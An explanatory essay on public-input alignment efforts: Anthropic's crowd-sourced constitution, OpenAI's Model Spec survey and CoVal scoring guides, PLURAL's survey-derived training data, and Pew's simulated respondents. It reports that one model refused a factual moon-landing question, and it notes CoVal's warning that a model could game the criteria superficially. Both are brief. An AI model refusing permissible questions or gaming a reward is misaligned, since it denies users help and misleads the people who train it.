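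Other principles had little definite meaning to translate. One is to choose the answer with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the answer that is "as smart as possible". The public approved these words, but their meaning depends on how the model interprets them. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, earlier research found that a few general principles can make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones give finer control over its behaviour.

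### From rules to a trained model

The team trained its model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does some of the judging that human raters do in RLHF. One model writes two answers to a prompt, which is often designed to invite a harmful reply. Another model picks the answer that better fits one of the principles. These choices are used to train a reward model, and the rest is the same as in RLHF.

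No member of the public compared any answers. The model still learned to be helpful from paid raters' judgments, and the constitution affected only its training to be harmless. The public also did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict. If one answer is friendlier and the other more concise, the choice between them depends on which principle the training software happens to apply.

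Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its rules described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Paid raters noticed little difference in helpfulness. They slightly favoured one model on harmlessness, by a margin that implies it would win about 53% of comparisons. It isn't clear which model they favoured, because the team labels the same scores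 "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table.

Some individual answers differed more. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On questions of political opinion, the public model refused more often. Both patterns fit a constitution that stresses facts and impartiality. But the researchers wrote many of their prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

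They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's rules. The stereotype scores are encouraging but indirect evidence, since the public hadn't voted on how to answer that test. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

Huang and colleagues see the broad agreement among participants as a hopeful sign that public input could rise above party politics. Excluding those who passed, participants split about 88% to 12% on the median statement. But general statements are easy to agree on. Almost everyone can support a "fair" chatbot while disagreeing about what it should say on affirmative action. The team acknowledges this and suggests showing participants examples of a model's behaviour.

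### Comparing people's choices with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The company showed people answers on subjects where the right behaviour is disputed, instead of asking them to read the document. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

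To compare the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, read the document and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules, not the share of people who approve of the rules themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret them differently. GPT-5 had also learned from human preferences during its earlier training, so its judgments might match people's even where the Model Spec gives no clear guidance. But OpenAI chose contentious prompts, and agreement about everyday requests could well be higher.

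OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as people's wish for a chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but a researcher couldn't read the explanations of a million people.

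### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, reproduces the old and new versions of one rule. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and specifies that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording is clearer, but it doesn't obviously allow much that the old wording prohibited.

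OpenAI turned down two requests that would have made a larger difference. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and better safeguards first.

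These are reasonable grounds for not treating poll results as binding. Participants judged each answer separately, so someone who approved of an erotic story had no reason to think about how OpenAI would keep it from children. A ranking of four answers also can't measure the harm a political message may do when a campaign sends out ten million versions of it, even if a single version looks harmless.

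Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adult users after all. Altman defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The survey may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI had already favoured the idea, so the timing is weak evidence that the public changed the company's mind.

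### Turning people's reasons into a score

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published another part of the same study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. *CoVal* used these ratings to build a scoring guide for each of 986 prompts. Unlike a ranking, a guide shows why people preferred an answer.

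The full guides keep criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. To make a short version of each guide, the researchers had language models merge similar criteria and keep up to four that were popular and compatible, with some human review. The short guide for the Senegal question lists a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, and leaves out both participants' requests.

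In the full guides, each criterion's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average scores 5 × 2 = 10 points. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had written, so each of those has only one rating, and it also scores 10 points if the participant who wrote it rates it 10. This helps unusual concerns survive, but it means one enthusiastic participant can have as much influence on the scores as sixteen moderate ones.

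To test the scores, 982 people, about 70% of them from the original study, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of pairs, presumably because averaging removes some individual differences. Both results are better than chance, but a reward model whose scores often fail to match individuals' preferences would still be risky to use for training. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model could learn to meet the criteria only superficially, and they present the guides mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research.

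### PLURAL: survey answers turned into conversations

Both companies collected new opinions from about a thousand people. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead used existing answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a similar European study. It covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face, which reaches people who would never join an online panel and makes it hard for AI agents to pose as respondents.

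The team started with 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 about what people ought to do or value, such as how important family is compared with leisure. It dropped questions about personal habits and about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. It then chose 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, matching each country's population on sex, age and education.

Next, a language model received one respondent's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. It wrote five training examples, each with a user's request, an answer the respondent would presumably prefer and one they would not. For example, if a woman in Brazil told her interviewer that family was very important and work less so, the model might invent a user who has been offered a promotion in a distant city. The preferred answer would advise him to stay near his parents, and the rejected one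 would advise him to take the job. A second step made both answers longer and more like a chatbot's.

Agarwal and colleagues put the total at roughly 500,000 examples, although five examples per person for each of 41 groups of questions would make 410,000 for 2,000 people. Both totals work out to at least 200 examples per respondent, and the respondents saw none of them. The examples are therefore much less informative than the same number of separate human judgments.

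The team checked how much of the original information the invented examples preserved. A simple statistical model could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the invented examples, compared with 20% by guessing. The examples therefore preserved much of the difference between countries, though some of the accuracy may come from cultural details that the language models added rather than from the respondents' values.

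### Do the trained models reflect their countries?

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They then gave each copy 900 dilemmas from a test based on GLOBE, a study of 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as how far people accept unequal power, and the team compared each copy's average scores with the managers' scores for the same country.

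Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India) relative to the untrained model. The real survey answers seem to have helped, because with equal amounts of training data for India, PLURAL reduced the error by 18.1%, while examples based on invented personas reduced it by only 7.0%. The test is fairly demanding, since GLOBE uses different questions and different people from the survey behind the training data.

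The team then asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers from two models. One group compared PLURAL's model with the untrained one, and another compared it with a model trained on Community Alignment.

| PLURAL's model preferred to | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – | 57% |

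Neither Brazilian result was statistically significant, nor was the overall lead over Community Alignment. The evaluators also saw only 36 of the 900 dilemmas, which the team picked because the two models' automated scores differed most on them. The figures therefore show that people can notice the difference where it is large, but probably overstate how often users would notice it.

Evaluators were asked which answer was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, rather than which one they agreed with or would find useful. That was a sensible question for a small group in which young men were overrepresented. But an exaggerated portrait of a country might also seem typical, so the test can't easily distinguish representation from stereotype.

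Each model moved closer to its own country, but the five models still differed much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between them. The idealised training run described earlier suggests one reason. Suppose 60% of the examples from one country favour putting family first, compared with 80% from another. At β = 10, a model that starts out giving each answer half the time would end up putting family first 98% of the time if trained on the first country's examples and almost 100% if trained on the second's, so the 20-point gap would shrink to about two points.

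When the team instead trained models only to imitate the preferred answers, the models kept 30% of the variation. This result fits that explanation and means the data contain differences between countries that the main training method removed.

### What a language model adds to an answer

The survey respondents never discussed promotions or distant cities, so PLURAL depends on language models to guess what they would have said. A Pew Research Center test shows how badly models can misjudge people's opinions when they have to guess them. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) compared members of Pew's American survey panel with "digital twins", AI respondents that Claude Opus 4.6 simulated from profile information.

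Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. On almost half the questions, there was at least one option that no simulated respondent chose. On abortion, the simulation got the overall balance nearly right but lost the people with the firmest views:

| Abortion should be | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
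| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

The simulation also made groups look more uniform than they are. It estimated that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 43%. It also estimated that 86% of Democrats thought billionaires were bad for the country, when 45% did. Real people were about four times as likely as simulated ones to answer "not sure". On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is, while Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate.

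The 12-point error that Pew Research Center found in its test of simulated respondents doesn't apply to PLURAL. Pew's models had to predict answers they hadn't been given, whereas PLURAL's models start from a real person's answers. If someone told an interviewer that religion was unimportant to her, PLURAL's model is given that answer and doesn't have to predict it from her age and nationality.

But PLURAL's models still have to predict how she would apply her values in a situation the survey didn't mention, and the same tendencies could affect those predictions. A model might turn a mild preference for family into advice to refuse any promotion, or give every older Indian man the same kind of family dispute. Agarwal and colleagues divided the work among three companies' models, which should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks but not of the tendencies they all share.

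They also checked whether respondents from the same country still differed from one another as much as they had in the survey, and found a close match. However, the comparison used normalised distances. If the team divided each distance by the average distance, as its description of the results suggests, the check could detect some people becoming more alike than others, but not everyone becoming more alike to the same degree. A more direct test would show some of the survey's respondents the examples written on their behalf and ask which answers they prefer.

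### Public input and the developer's control

Developers present projects like these as ways to share power. The instructions for the Polis vote told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

The developers controlled nearly every step. Anthropic's team decided who could vote, which proposals were irrelevant, how many ideas to accept and how to word them. OpenAI chose the prompts and answers, then decided which of the public's wishes to adopt. It also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, concludes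 that final authority remains with the company, not the people it surveyed.

Some of this control is unavoidable, because someone has to write the first question and remove the spam. Huang and colleagues defend their process as fair because every participant had an equal chance to propose rules and vote on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can read and debate the principles in a written constitution, but not the thousands of private choices by crowdworkers that go into a reward model. Both teams also published their participants' responses, so a critic can rerun the Polis selection with a different cutoff and see which rules would have been added or lost.

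But publishing the data doesn't give participants a say in the result. OpenAI never asked them whether its proposed rules reflected what they had meant, and lists this among the study's limitations. Huang and colleagues don't mention asking their participants either. Doing so would not have been expensive. The team could have shown each of its 1,002 participants ten of the final principles, with pairs of answers the model had chosen between, and asked whether it had chosen correctly. Each of 100 principles would have received about 100 judgments.

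PLURAL's respondents had even less say, because they were answering a social survey, not advising an AI developer. Some of them said that men have more right to a job than women, or that taking a bribe can be justified, and the data set includes chatbot answers that defend those views. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to remove these answers because that would have imposed their own values, and they leave others to decide what a model should learn. But respondents were never asked whether they wanted a chatbot to repeat their views, and a man who believes he has more right to a job than his sister may not want a chatbot to tell her so when she asks for career advice.
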